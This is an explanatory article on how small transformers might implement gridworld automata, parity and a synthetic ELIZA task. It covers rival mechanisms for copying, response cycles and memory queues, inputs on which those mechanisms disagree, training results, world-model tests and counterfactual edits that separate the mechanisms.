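Each way of running the gridworld has inputs on which it should fail:

| Method | Attention layers for 100 inputs | Inputs on which it should fail |
|---|---|---|
| One update per layer | 100 | Sequences with more inputs than layers |
| Combining lists of moves | 7 | Sequences of more than 128 inputs, if the early ones still matter |
| Finding the last wall | 2 | Running totals that training did not cover |
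| Subtracting the lowest total | 2 | A push against the right wall, then a left move |

A sequence of 80 right moves should be difficult for a model that finds the last wall, just as 90 ones are for a parity model with a learned table of counts. The correct state is 3 from the third move onwards, but the running total reaches 80. If left and right moves are equally likely, only about one in a billion random sequences of 100 moves ends 60 or more steps from zero. A failure would show that the model relies on the running total, but would be equally consistent with the last method in the table. The sequence R R R R L distinguishes the two methods, because the correct state is 2 but subtracting the lowest total gives 3.

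Random tests may also fail to detect a model that ignores most of its input. In a four-state gridworld with equally likely left and right moves, the last 20 moves alone determine the state 99.7 per cent of the time, and the last 30 do so in all but about one case in 11,000. Researchers can catch a model that uses only recent moves by starting one sequence with R R and another with L R, then following each with 49 repetitions of L R. The last 98 inputs are identical, but the first sequence ends in state 2 and the second in state 1.

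If a network uses the two-layer construction, an early layer should have a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the inputs so far. The head's output should follow the running total even when that total is not a possible state, such as −1 at step 5 of the example. In a later layer, some heads should attend to the last time the automaton was at the left wall, and others to the last time it was at the right wall. Liu and colleagues found heads of all three kinds in a trained model.

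Researchers can change the totals to test whether the network uses them as the algorithm requires, which attention patterns alone cannot show. In the example, the answer depends on the difference between the totals at steps 5 and 6. If researchers raise only the total at step 6 by 1, the network should answer 2 instead of 1. If they raise the totals at every step by 1, including those before the first input, the answer should stay the same.

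## Working out rival ways to run ELIZA's rules

Friedman and colleagues break the task of replying as ELIZA does into four steps. The model divides the conversation into turns, compares each user sentence with every template, chooses a reassembly rule, and generates the reply one token at a time. Any words it copies come from the latest user sentence or a stored one. They describe two mechanisms for copying, two for the response cycle, and two for the memory queue. Either mechanism in each pair would produce ELIZA's replies.

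They wrote parts of the construction in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention and MLP layers. The construction is less detailed than the gridworld proof by Liu and colleagues because it assumes that an MLP can compute any function of the values at one position and does not give the weights.

### Dividing the conversation into turns

The input is the whole conversation so far, with one marker before each user sentence and another before each reply. The construction uses no position encodings (signals that mark each token's position), so the model must compute positions by counting. The number of markers up to a token gives its turn, and the number of tokens since the last marker gives its place within the turn.

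Attention computes averages, so it has to count indirectly. If a head spreads its attention equally over c tokens, and one of them has the value 1 while the others have 0, the result is 1/c. An MLP then uses a stored table to convert 1/c to c. The table needs an entry for every possible count, so the designer must fix the largest number of turns and the longest turn in advance. Large counts are also harder to tell apart, because the difference between 1/c and 1/(c+1) shrinks from about 0.009 when c is 10 to about 0.0001 when c is 100. Friedman and colleagues expect a model that counts this way to fail on conversations with more turns, or longer turns, than those in its training data.

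### Matching a template one symbol at a time

A template can be turned into an automaton whose states are the template's prefixes, meaning its first symbol, its first two symbols, and so on. For the template a0b0, the states are a, a0, a0b and a0b0. Each layer checks one more symbol, at every position in the sentence at once:

- If the new symbol is a wildcard, the longer prefix matches wherever the shorter one matched at some earlier position.
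- If it is a letter that follows another letter, the current token must be that letter, and the shorter prefix must match at the position just before.
- If it is a letter that follows a wildcard, the current token must be that letter, and the shorter prefix must match at the same position. This allows the wildcard to stand for no words at all.

Here is the process for the sentence accbabc, an example from the paper's appendix:

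| | a | c | c | b | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: matches a | yes | | | | | | |
| Layer 2: matches a0 | | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Layer 3: matches a0b | | | | yes | | yes | |
| Layer 4: matches a0b0 | | | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Longest match (group) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first layer marks only the first letter because the template has to start where the sentence starts. The last row splits the sentence into a, cc, b and abc. The second b matches both a0b and a0b0, and the longer prefix puts it in group 4, as ELIZA's earliest-match rule requires.

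Each layer needs only two attention heads, however many templates the script contains. One head averages over all earlier positions in the turn, and the other attends to the previous position. Each template has its own entry in the vector, and that entry is 1 where the template's prefix matches and 0 elsewhere, so a single head can average the entries for all the templates at once. An average above 0 means there was at least one earlier match. More templates require a longer vector but no extra layers.

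Longer templates require extra layers. In the main ELIZA data, a template can have up to four wildcards, with up to three letters before the first, between each pair and after the last, for a maximum of 19 symbols. The transformers that Friedman and colleagues trained have only eight layers, so they cannot be using one layer per symbol for templates this long. A compressed version would fit because it handles each wildcard and the letters after it in a single layer, with additional heads to check several letters at once, so four wildcards take four layers.

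Some sentences are hard to split correctly at first because a position in a decoder-only model cannot use later tokens. The template 0ab should split bacaab into baca, a and b. But each a might be the start of the final "ab", so the layers put the six letters in groups 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Only the b at the end shows that the first two a's belong to group 1. The model can correct the groups when it generates a reply, because it has the whole sentence by then.

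Friedman and colleagues propose only this one mechanism for template matching, and their later experiments do not test it against an alternative.

### Copying by content or by position

Suppose the user's sentence is acdecdfbg, the template is a0b0 and the reassembly rule is h2. The groups are a, cdecdf, b and g. The reply should be h followed by group 2, or hcdecdf.

An induction head can copy the group by finding where the last few tokens occurred before and copying the token that came next. Each position in the user's sentence stores its group and the n tokens before it. As the model generates the reply, the head attends to the position in the group being copied whose preceding tokens best match the last n tokens copied. If several positions match equally well, it attends to the earliest.

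Position-based attention ignores which letters are in the group. Attention heads count the tokens in each group, and an MLP works out where to copy from:

next position = tokens before the group + tokens already copied from it + 1.

There is one token before group 2, so the model copies first from position 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and last from position 1 + 5 + 1 = 7. With an induction head that compares two tokens, the two methods give:

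| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | h | c | d | e | c | d | f |
| Last letters copied | | none | c | cd | de | ec | cd |
| Induction head's output | h | c | d | e | c | d | **e** |
| Position to copy | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Position-based output | h | c | d | e | c | d | f |

The induction head makes an error at step 7. The letters "cd" occur twice in the group, first before e and then before f, and the head uses the earlier occurrence, so it outputs e instead of f. A head that compared three tokens would get this right, because only f comes after "ecd". But for any n, a head that compared n tokens would still fail if a sequence of n letters occurred twice with different letters after it.

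The faulty reply, hcdecde, still has the right length because Friedman and colleagues have the model count tokens to determine when a group ends, even when it copies with an induction head. With matching alone, the model would keep repeating "cde" and never reach f.

Choosing what to copy and choosing when to stop are therefore separate problems. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) isolate the second by asking models to copy strings of a single repeated letter, so the next letter is never in doubt. One type of two-layer transformer they trained predicted all 2,000 letters correctly but never predicted the end marker. The language model Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when they asked it to copy 300 b's.

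There is good evidence that transformers can learn induction heads. Huang and colleagues extracted a program from a transformer trained to copy strings in which no token occurs twice. The program first retrieves the token before each position, then finds the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. One token of context is always enough to copy such strings. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found that transformers trained to copy strings without repeated tokens also did well on longer strings, but those trained on strings with repeats did poorly on longer ones.

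Position-based copying would handle the repeats, but it needs exact arithmetic. In the example, with only the marker between sentence and reply, each copied letter appears ten places after the original. If the user's sentence had one more letter at the end, the distance would be eleven, so a head that always looks back the same distance cannot copy sentences of different lengths correctly. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer can copy every string of 0s and 1s up to five symbols long if its attention depends only on content and relative distance. The paper also proves that two layers with the position encoding used in most current language models are enough, at least up to a length that depends on the size of the weights. The first layer can compute features of each token's position, and the second can use them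 to align the copy with the original.

The ELIZA transformers have no position encodings, so they must get information about position from averages such as 1/c, which the computer rounds. Guo and colleagues prove that, because of this rounding, after enough copies of the same token another copy no longer changes the output, so the model cannot stop at the right place. The proof assumes that the computer adds the terms of each average in order, rounding as it goes. For eight layers and 16-bit numbers, it guarantees this failure only after 524,288 repetitions. The ELIZA conversations are at most 512 tokens long, so the proof does not rule out position-based copying for them.

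A trained model may also combine the two methods. Wen and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer to copy strings of 0s and 1s. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which a position-based method could use as reference points, and some went to tokens a fixed distance back, as an induction head requires. In the second layer, the head attended to the correct token and to wrong ones nearby. They conclude that the model uses a mixture, which would explain why it makes mistakes on repetitive strings and fails on strings longer than those in training.

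### Counting matches or reading the last reply

The response cycle raises a similar choice. If a template has M reassembly rules, the model can count how many times the template has matched so far and take the remainder after dividing by M. This is the one-layer parity method with a different divisor, so the MLP needs a table for each value of M in the script.

As with parity, such a counter may not work for counts larger than those in training. C-RASP is a version of RASP designed to capture what transformers can learn from short inputs and then apply to longer ones. According to Huang and colleagues, a transformer is more likely to handle longer inputs if a short C-RASP program can solve the task. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that no C-RASP program computes parity, which is the response cycle for a template with two rules. In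 the basic form of the language, no program can tell whether a string's length is a multiple of a fixed number such as 3 or 5. These results are about programs, so they support a prediction about trained transformers but don't prove it.

The alternative is the intermediate-output mechanism, which uses ELIZA's earlier replies. The layers that match the user's sentences to templates can also match the replies to reassembly rules. A head then attends to the most recent reply that came from the current template, and the model uses the next rule on the list. Suppose the template for "sorry" has four rules and the user says "sorry" for the fifth time. A counter divides 5 by 4 and gets a remainder of 1, so it uses the first rule. The intermediate-output mechanism follows the same steps however many times the user has apologized: it finds the latest reply, "I've told you that apologies are not required",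 which came from the fourth rule, and returns to the first.

This mechanism depends on recognising which rule produced a reply. If a template cycled through the replies A, B, A and C, A would be followed by B at one point in the cycle and by C at another. To choose between them, the model would also need the reply before A. This problem never arises in the synthetic data because every rule begins with its own two letters.

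The mechanisms also differ in how a wrong reply affects later ones. A counter uses only the user's sentences, so one wrong reply has no effect on the next. With the intermediate-output mechanism, a wrong reply shifts the rest of the cycle.

The null template is an exception in the main ELIZA data, because a null input advances its cycle even when ELIZA answers from the memory queue:

| User's input | Correct reply | Rule after the last stock reply |
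|---|---|---|
| null | stock reply 1 | none yet |
| A, to be stored | ordinary reply to A | not needed |
| null | A, from the queue | not needed |
| null | stock reply 3 | **stock reply 2** |

The last input is the third null input, so the correct answer is stock reply 3. But the latest stock reply in the conversation is number 1, so a model that takes the next one would give number 2. It could correct this by adding the number of queue replies since that stock reply, but it would have to count again.

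### Tracking the queue or counting earlier reads

A model also has two ways to use the memory queue. One is to run the gridworld automaton and subtract the queue's length from the number of sentences stored so far, which gives the number already read.

The model can also work out how many stored sentences ELIZA has already read by counting its earlier replies that came from the queue. If fewer sentences have been read than stored, the model reads the next one. Take the sequence A, null, null, B, C, null, where A, B and C are sentences to store. By the last input, the user has stored three sentences and ELIZA has read one of them, at turn 2, so the model should read the second, B. The gridworld automaton has to detect that the null input at turn 3 is a push against the left wall, but a model that counts replies can ignore that input because ELIZA gave a stock reply.

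Friedman and colleagues point out that counting replies takes fewer attention heads and does not limit the length of the queue. But it does limit the total number of sentences stored over a conversation, because the model needs a separate code for each one to retrieve it. The gridworld version presumably has the same limit, since it too must find a sentence by its number. A failure after the user has stored many sentences would not show which mechanism the model uses.

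*ELIZA is Turing Complete* (Hay and Millican, 2022) runs a Turing machine in ELIZA by representing the machine's tape as a sentence and its states as keywords. Friedman and colleagues show that a transformer could do the same by rereading its own output and writing out the whole tape after every step, which takes about T² tokens for a computation of T steps.

### Inputs on which the rivals disagree

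A test can favour one mechanism over another only if they predict different replies, which they rarely do for random sentences. A group of ten random letters has about a 4 per cent chance of containing a two-letter sequence that occurs twice with different letters after it. For three-letter sequences the chance is about 0.1 per cent, so a model with a three-token induction head would copy about 999 in 1,000 such groups correctly. To distinguish this model from a position-based one, researchers need to generate sentences with many repeated phrases.

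The two mechanisms for the response cycle, counting matches and reading the last reply, are harder to tell apart. Except on the null template, they give the same answer at every turn of a correct conversation, as long as the counts stay within the range the model learned. Researchers can make them disagree by changing an earlier reply. If the first "sorry" received the third reply instead of the first, a model that counts matches would still give the second reply at the next "sorry", but a model that reads the last reply would give the fourth.

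The same approach works for the queue. In the sequence A, null, null, B, C, null, researchers can replace the reply at turn 2, which read A from the queue, with a stock reply. A model that runs the gridworld from the user's inputs would still read B at turn 6, while one that counts earlier reads would count none and read A.

Tests with longer inputs are harder to interpret. If a model fails on conversations with more turns than it saw in training, the cause may be how it numbers the turns, which every mechanism here relies on. A better test of the counter would keep the usual number of turns but repeat one template more often than usual. To test copying, researchers can make one group longer and the others shorter, so that the sentence keeps its normal length. They should also check the model's mistakes, because errors in position arithmetic would produce letters from the wrong place, whereas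 an induction head could copy the right letters and still stop too early or too late.

| Subtask | Mechanism | What it needs | Where it should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Induction head | The group and previous n tokens stored at each position, and a head to match them | Phrases of n or more tokens that recur in a group with different continuations |
| Copying | Position-based attention | Heads to count the tokens in each group, and an MLP for the arithmetic | Groups longer than those in training |
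| Response cycle | Counting matches modulo M | A head that counts over the whole conversation, and an MLP table for each M | Templates that match more often than in training |
| Response cycle | Using the rule after the last reply | Layers that recognise replies, and a head that finds the latest one | Lists with repeated rules, unrecognisable replies, altered replies, and null inputs after a queue read |
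| Memory queue | Gridworld automaton | Two attention layers, with 2S + 1 heads in the second | More than S sentences waiting, or too many stored in total |
| Memory queue | Counting earlier reads | Layers that recognise queue replies, and heads that count reads and stored sentences | Unrecognisable or altered queue replies, or too many sentences stored in total |

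## Training a model and reading its errors

The rival mechanisms for the gridworld and for ELIZA agree on nearly all ordinary inputs, so a model's correct answers are weak evidence about which one it uses. Its errors can be better evidence. A single wrong state proves that a network does not simulate the gridworld exactly, and the inputs that cause errors suggest what its answers depend on.

Most error patterns have more than one possible cause, so the most useful experiments change one thing, such as the training data, and keep everything else the same.

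### Nineteen automata

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 semiautomata. Seven are counters that wrap round, with two to eight states. Two combine several parity counters, two are gridworlds, and one matches opening and closing brackets. In the other seven, every input can be undone but the order of the inputs matters. Each training sequence had 100 random inputs, and the code generated new sequences for every batch so that a model could not memorise them. They did 20 runs at each depth.

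The best runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on every machine, but typical runs were often much worse:

| Machine | States | Layers | Best of 20 runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 4 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Gridworld | 9 | 1 | 92.2% | 91.4% |
| Gridworld | 9 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Half the orderings of four objects | 12 | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| Half the orderings of five objects | 60 | 7 | 100% | 77.2% |
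| All orderings of five objects | 120 | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

These percentages are per position, not per sequence. If a model gets 99 per cent of positions right and its errors are independent, about 63 per cent of its 100-step sequences contain at least one error.

The number of layers a model needs is also a poor guide to its algorithm. The 12-state machine needed more layers than the 60-state one, although only the 12-state machine is solvable. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger machines may be easier to learn because each correct state in the training data carries more information. The doubling method needs seven layers for 100 inputs, but a six-layer model had already reached 98.8 per cent on the 60-state machine, so there was no sharp threshold at seven.

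The gridworlds were among the easiest machines. Two layers were enough for nine states, which is consistent with the last-wall construction, although these models had fewer heads than it requires. But a single layer, which is too shallow for the construction, did almost as well with four states. An approximate method is good enough here because the sequences are random. Counting back from the current step, it takes an average of only six moves to determine the state of a four-state gridworld, whatever came before them. With nine states it takes 36.

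### When the count is unusual

A parity model that counts 1s learns only from the counts that occur in training. To test for this weakness, Liu and colleagues trained parity models on sequences of 40 fair bits. About one in 11 million such sequences contains 36 or more 1s. They then tested the models on sequences with between 5 and 95 per cent 1s.

When they sorted the test sequences by their number of 1s, accuracy again fell as the share of 1s moved away from half. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, made no errors on these sequences. We would expect both results if the transformers count and the LSTM tracks the current state.

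The transformers did worse on low counts than on high ones, which doesn't fit the one-layer counting construction. Low counts are common in training, since nearly every sequence passes through a count of 4 near its beginning, but a count of only 4 at position 40 is rare. The construction would handle that case correctly because it computes the same number for a count of 4 at any position. Liu and colleagues think their models had learned a link between count and position. When they shifted the position numbers by a random amount during training, accuracy at low counts improved considerably.

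Another transformer was trained to use the sequential method. It wrote the state after each input on a scratchpad, and its attention favoured recent tokens. It stayed accurate whatever the proportion of 1s in the input, and on sequences of up to 128 bits after training on 40 bits. The scratchpad alone did not help with longer sequences, since a model can still use a shortcut that doesn't depend on the written states. The comparison is good evidence that the shortcut models' failures come from their method and not from a general inability of transformers to compute parity.

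Ordinary transformers did badly on sequences longer than 40 bits, partly because the running totals were unfamiliar and partly because longer sequences contain positions the model has never seen. Randomly shifting the positions improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of encoding positions for the nine-state gridworld. Both gave similar accuracy at length 40, but one was much worse at length 80. The running totals were the same for both, so unfamiliar totals cannot explain the difference.

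### Later work on the same failures

More recent experiments clarify the link between shortcuts and these failures. *Learning through Internalization* begins with transformers that write out every state of an automaton, then removes the written states a few at a time during further training until the model must give the final state directly. In its examples with 25 inputs, the same network's accuracy on sequences with unusually high or low totals fell as more of the written states were removed. The shift to direct answers also worked better in wide networks than in deep ones with the same number of parameters, which is some evidence against the idea that each written step turns into a layer.

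Transformers that write out their steps do not always generalise to longer sequences. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can teach a one-layer transformer to track states in this way. The trained model also works on much longer sequences when it tracks counters that wrap round, but it generalises poorly on machines that can put objects into any order.

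*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) presents evidence that, without written steps, transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each sequence length, whereas recurrent networks reuse one across lengths. Transformers learned to handle one fixed length fairly efficiently but needed far more data to handle several.

The gap between the two types of network remained in November 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks into four levels of difficulty and tests models on sequences of up to about 64,000 state changes. The easiest level involves variables that a program sets once and never changes. The gridworld belongs to the second level, in which repeating an input eventually stops having any effect, as right moves do at the right wall. Parity belongs to the third. Models with recurrent parts generalised fully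 to longer sequences on all three of these levels, while transformers did not even on the easiest.

Tracking a variable that never changes requires no counting, so unfamiliar counts cannot explain every failure on long inputs. The paper cites earlier proofs that transformers with fixed numerical precision can express every task on the easiest level, so the failures on these tasks must come from the solutions that training finds.

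On the hardest level, which includes arbitrary reorderings of five objects, the transformers did not learn even sequences of the lengths used in training. Liu and colleagues' transformers had learned this task for sequences of 100 inputs, but only in their best runs with 13 or more layers and with the correct state given at every step.

### Choosing a rule and applying it

An ELIZA reply can be wrong in more ways than a gridworld state can. Friedman and colleagues used the GPT-2 architecture without its position encodings, with eight layers, 12 attention heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. They trained the models from scratch on 100,000 conversations, kept another 20,000 for testing, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The models learned to predict ELIZA's replies but not the user's sentences.

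They measured full-reply accuracy, which requires every letter to be correct, and prefix accuracy, which checks only the first two letters. These two letters are different for every reassembly rule. Suppose the correct reply is qzcdecdf, where qz is the prefix and the rest comes from the user's sentence. A model that outputs qzcdecde used the right rule but copied the last letter incorrectly, while one that outputs mxcdecdf used the wrong rule but copied correctly.

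The separation is less clear for replies from the memory queue. Those replies rotate through four rules, so the prefix shows the position in the rotation but not which stored sentence the model has read. If the model produces the right prefix and then copies the wrong memory, the prefix is still scored as correct. Distinguishing this from an ordinary copying error requires comparing the copied letters with each stored sentence.

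The models soon chose the right rule almost every time, except on null inputs when the queue was empty. They took longer to learn to produce full replies. At the end of training, accuracy was high but not perfect, and slightly lower on later turns than on the first.

Friedman and colleagues then looked for features of the conversation that went with errors:

- **Copying.** Accuracy fell considerably as the number of letters to copy increased, but only slightly with the number of separate groups.
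- **Memory queue.** Accuracy fell with the distance back to the stored sentence and with the number of times the conversation had already used the queue.
- **Null inputs.** The models made no errors when the user had stored nothing. When the queue had been in use but was now empty, accuracy fell with the number of sentences stored.

The copying result does not favour either mechanism, because any method with a small, constant chance of error per letter will do worse on longer replies. A reply can contain up to 40 copied letters. With 99.5 per cent accuracy per letter, a model would copy ten letters correctly 95 per cent of the time and 40 letters 82 per cent of the time. The two queue results are also hard to separate, since a long conversation tends to have both more queue operations and more distant memories.

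### What advances the null template's cycle

A model may have made errors on null inputs because it treated an empty queue as if it still held a sentence, or because it lost track of its position in the cycle of five stock replies. In the original data, the last stock reply was not enough to determine that position, because null inputs answered from the queue also advanced the cycle.

Friedman and colleagues tested the second explanation with a new set of conversations, in which they changed the rule so that only a stock reply advanced the cycle. If the user sends a null input, then a sentence to store, then two more null inputs, the last reply is now stock reply 2 instead of 3. The script and the training method stayed the same.

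The new models did better overall, and their accuracy on null inputs fell much less steeply as the number of stored sentences rose. Many of the original errors must therefore have come from losing track of the position in the cycle. The remaining decline suggests that tracking the queue was also difficult.

The improvement under the new rule favours the intermediate-output mechanism. The new rule should be harder for a model that works only from the user's sentences, because the model can no longer count all the null inputs and has to work out which ones arrived when the queue was empty. The new rule is easier for a model that reads ELIZA's earlier replies, because the next stock reply is always the one after the last one used. This evidence is indirect, since the comparison is between models trained on different data. Editing the replies in a conversation tests the same mechanism within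 a single model.

### Copying repeated phrases

To compare the two copying mechanisms, Friedman and colleagues varied how repetitive the user's sentences were. They used single-turn conversations and a simpler script with 15 templates besides the null template. Each template had two wildcards and one reassembly rule, which copied both groups. Groups could be up to 20 letters long. They trained on 32,000 conversations and tested on 16,000.

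The parameter α controls the repetition. For each group, the code draws a probability for each of the 26 letters and then uses these probabilities to draw the group's letters. A small α makes the probabilities very unequal, so one or two letters dominate, while a large α makes them nearly equal. The chance that two letters drawn for the same group are identical is (α + 1)/(26α + 1), which is 80 per cent for α = 0.01, 31 per cent for α = 0.1 and 4 per cent for α = 100.

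Friedman and colleagues trained models on four datasets, with α between 0.01 and 100, and tested each model on all four kinds of data. The model trained with α = 100 did well on sentences like those it was trained on but very badly on repetitive ones. One would expect this weakness from an induction head, which finds its place by matching the last few letters.

The model trained on the most repetitive data (α = 0.01) also failed to learn a general method, and did poorly on more varied sentences. Many of its training groups would have consisted of one letter repeated, and a model can copy those by getting the letter and the length right, without keeping track of its place. The model trained with α = 0.1 generalised best. Its data had enough repetition to make simple matching unreliable, but enough variety that the order of the letters mattered.

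A test with groups of up to 50 letters is further evidence that models trained on varied sentences copy by content. Models trained with α of 1 or more handled these longer groups better than models trained on repetitive data. Position-based copying should have trouble with positions beyond those in training, whereas an induction head needs only the preceding letters.

Friedman and colleagues also examined attention in the final layer. At each copying step, they compared the scores for two kinds of token from other sentences. The first kind had the right preceding letters but was in the wrong position, and the second was in the right position but had different preceding letters. They report that models trained with α of 1 or more scored the first kind higher once at least three letters matched. Only the model trained with α = 0.1 favoured position even for the longest matches they tested.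 All the models gave higher scores to longer matches, so none ignored content.

The accuracy results are firmer evidence than these scores, which the paper interprets inconsistently. Positive values in the plot mean a preference for content according to the main text, but a preference for position according to the appendix. The transfer results between datasets are consistent with the main text.

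Within each model, most of the 12 heads in the final layer showed a similar pattern, as if the model had several copies of the same mechanism. But no head matched either mechanism cleanly, so there may be no single answer to which mechanism a model uses, even for a task as simple as copying a group of letters.

### Different histories, same state

The definition of a state suggests a more systematic way to use outputs. Two histories that end in the same state should give the same outputs under every continuation, and two that end in different states should give different outputs under at least one. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result about automata, guarantees that such a distinguishing continuation exists in any automaton without redundant states.

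With S = 3 and a start at 0, the gridworld histories R and R R L L L R both end in state 1, so a model should give the same answers after both, whatever moves follow. The running totals of right moves minus left moves are 1 and 0, so a model that reported the total would get the second history wrong. R and R R end in different states, 1 and 2, so the model should distinguish them.

Some mistakes appear only after a further move. R R R and R R R R both end in state 3, and adding up the moves and capping the final sum at 3 gives the right answer for both. After a left move, the same method gives 3 instead of 2 for the longer history.

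Longer continuations matter more when the output reveals less about the state. Liu and colleagues also trained models on a nine-state gridworld in which the output was only whether the automaton was at a wall, and the best run was 100 per cent accurate on sequences of 40 moves. States 4 and 5 give the same output, and still do after one or two more moves. Three right moves distinguish them, because the automaton reaches the wall from 5 but not from 4.

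Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into two measurements for models that generate sequences. Compression measures whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. Distinction measures whether it finds the continuations that are possible from one state but not from another. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a threshold, usually 1 per cent.

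The usual test checks only whether the next token is valid, which can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states because columns are almost never full.

They applied their measurements to transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One dataset contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third contained random walks. They also tested what happened when they replaced some of a model's turns with other valid turns, as a detour would. A perfect model would score 1 or 100 per cent in every column:

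| Training routes | Valid next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 1% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

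Precision here is the share of the differences the model finds that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it finds. The model trained on random walks separated different states almost perfectly, but for half the states it treated two routes to the same place as leading to different places. Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time, so ordinary testing would have ranked them about equal.

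The random walks also supplied far more training data, 91 million sequences against 2.9 million shortest routes. The amount of data probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the dataset with altered distances had 31 million sequences and gave no better results than the smallest one. Similarly, for the board game Othello, a model trained on artificial games did well on both measurements, while one trained on championship games did badly.

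These scores depend on the probability threshold. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoided using a threshold in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* by searching directly for failures. They trained 24 transformers on chess games, then had a program play against each one. The program made only legal moves, choosing those after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The models trained on the largest datasets had made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests, but the program forced all 24 models to make illegal moves.

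The program's success rate depended heavily on how the game began. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in under 40 per cent of games that started from openings in the training data, and in 86 per cent of games that started with 60 random legal moves. Choosing the legal moves to which the model gave the lowest probability, a method from Vafa and colleagues, worked only about as well as choosing at random. A demanding test therefore needs inputs aimed at a likely error, not just unusual ones.

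Many of the chess models also became unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. This resembles the failures on longer automaton sequences, although chess has far too many positions to check them all.

Recurrent networks may pass compression tests more easily because of how they learn. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), recurrent networks trained on parity gradually merged the internal states for different histories until they formed a finite automaton. A one-layer transformer trained on modular subtraction showed merging in its attention pattern but not in its hidden layer. The transformer result comes from a single small task, but it fits the idea that a transformer can give the right state while representing the histories that lead to it differently, as a counting network does.

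Even a perfect score on these tests would not rule out some rival algorithms. If ELIZA has four replies to "sorry", the response cycle is in the same state after one "sorry" as after five, so the next "sorry" should get the second reply in both cases. A model that counts matches will pass this test if it can count to six, and so will a model that reads ELIZA's last reply.

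## Editing earlier replies to separate rival mechanisms

A counterfactual edit is a change to one earlier part of a transcript, made to see how a later reply changes. It can separate the rival ELIZA mechanisms, which agree on almost every correct conversation. The test takes four steps:

1. Choose a correct conversation that uses the same mechanism at least twice, such as one in which a template matches twice.
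2. Replace ELIZA's reply at the earlier turn, and keep every user sentence as it was.
3. Work out which reply each rival mechanism would give at the later turn.
4. Run the model at that turn and record whether its reply matches one prediction, the other or neither.

The third step should come before the fourth. An unfamiliar transcript might confuse a model and so change its reply. A change is therefore good evidence for a mechanism only if the mechanism predicts that specific change.

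### Moving the response cycle

Take a template with three reassembly rules, r0, r1 and r2, which ELIZA uses in that order. The user types three sentences that match the template, and the researcher replaces the second reply, r1, with r2:

| | First match | Second match | Third match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | r0 | r1 | r2 |
| Edited conversation | r0 | **r2** | to be tested |
| Prediction from counting the user's matching sentences | | | r2 |
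| Prediction from using the rule after the last reply | | | r0 |

The user has still typed three matching sentences, so a counter still arrives at r2. The intermediate-output mechanism reads the latest reply, which uses r2, and goes back to r0 because r2 is the last rule on the list. A reply from r1 would match neither prediction. It could come from a model that picks the rule ELIZA has used least, since r1 no longer appears in the conversation.

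With this edit, the counter predicts r2, which is also the latest reply, so a model that avoids repeating itself would also move away from r2. Replacing r1 with r0 avoids this problem, because the counter then predicts r2, the intermediate-output mechanism predicts r1, and neither repeats the latest reply. Friedman and colleagues allowed any other rule on the list as the replacement, so their design covers both kinds of edit.

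Longer lists of reassembly rules give stronger evidence, because a model that picked rules at random would match the intermediate-output prediction half the time with two rules but only a fifth of the time with five, the most in the data.

### Hiding a read from the queue

For the memory queue, suppose the user stores A and B and then sends two null inputs. The edit removes the evidence that ELIZA has read A:

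| User's input | Original reply | Reply in the edited conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary reply to A | unchanged |
| B | ordinary reply to B | unchanged |
| null | A, from the queue | **stock reply** |
| null | B, from the queue | to be tested |

Editing the earlier replies leaves the user's inputs unchanged. A gridworld counter works from those inputs, so it still moves right twice and left once, which means ELIZA has already read memory A and the next is B. A model that counts earlier queue replies finds none after the edit, so it reads A.

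A model could also reasonably give a second stock reply, which would match neither prediction. ELIZA gives a stock reply only when its queue is empty, so the model could treat the edited reply as a sign that the queue was empty.

The two predicted replies also differ in wording, because queue replies rotate through four rules. The counter predicts memory B in the second wording, and the intermediate-output mechanism predicts memory A in the first. A reply with B in the first wording would suggest that the model selects the memory and the wording by different methods.

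### What the models did

Friedman and colleagues ran both tests on their trained models. In the cycle test, they replaced one reply with another from the same template's list and checked the next reply to that template. In the queue test, they replaced one queue reply with a fixed stock reply and checked the next read from the queue. Their released data contain about 23,000 rows for the cycle test and just under 10,000 for the queue test.

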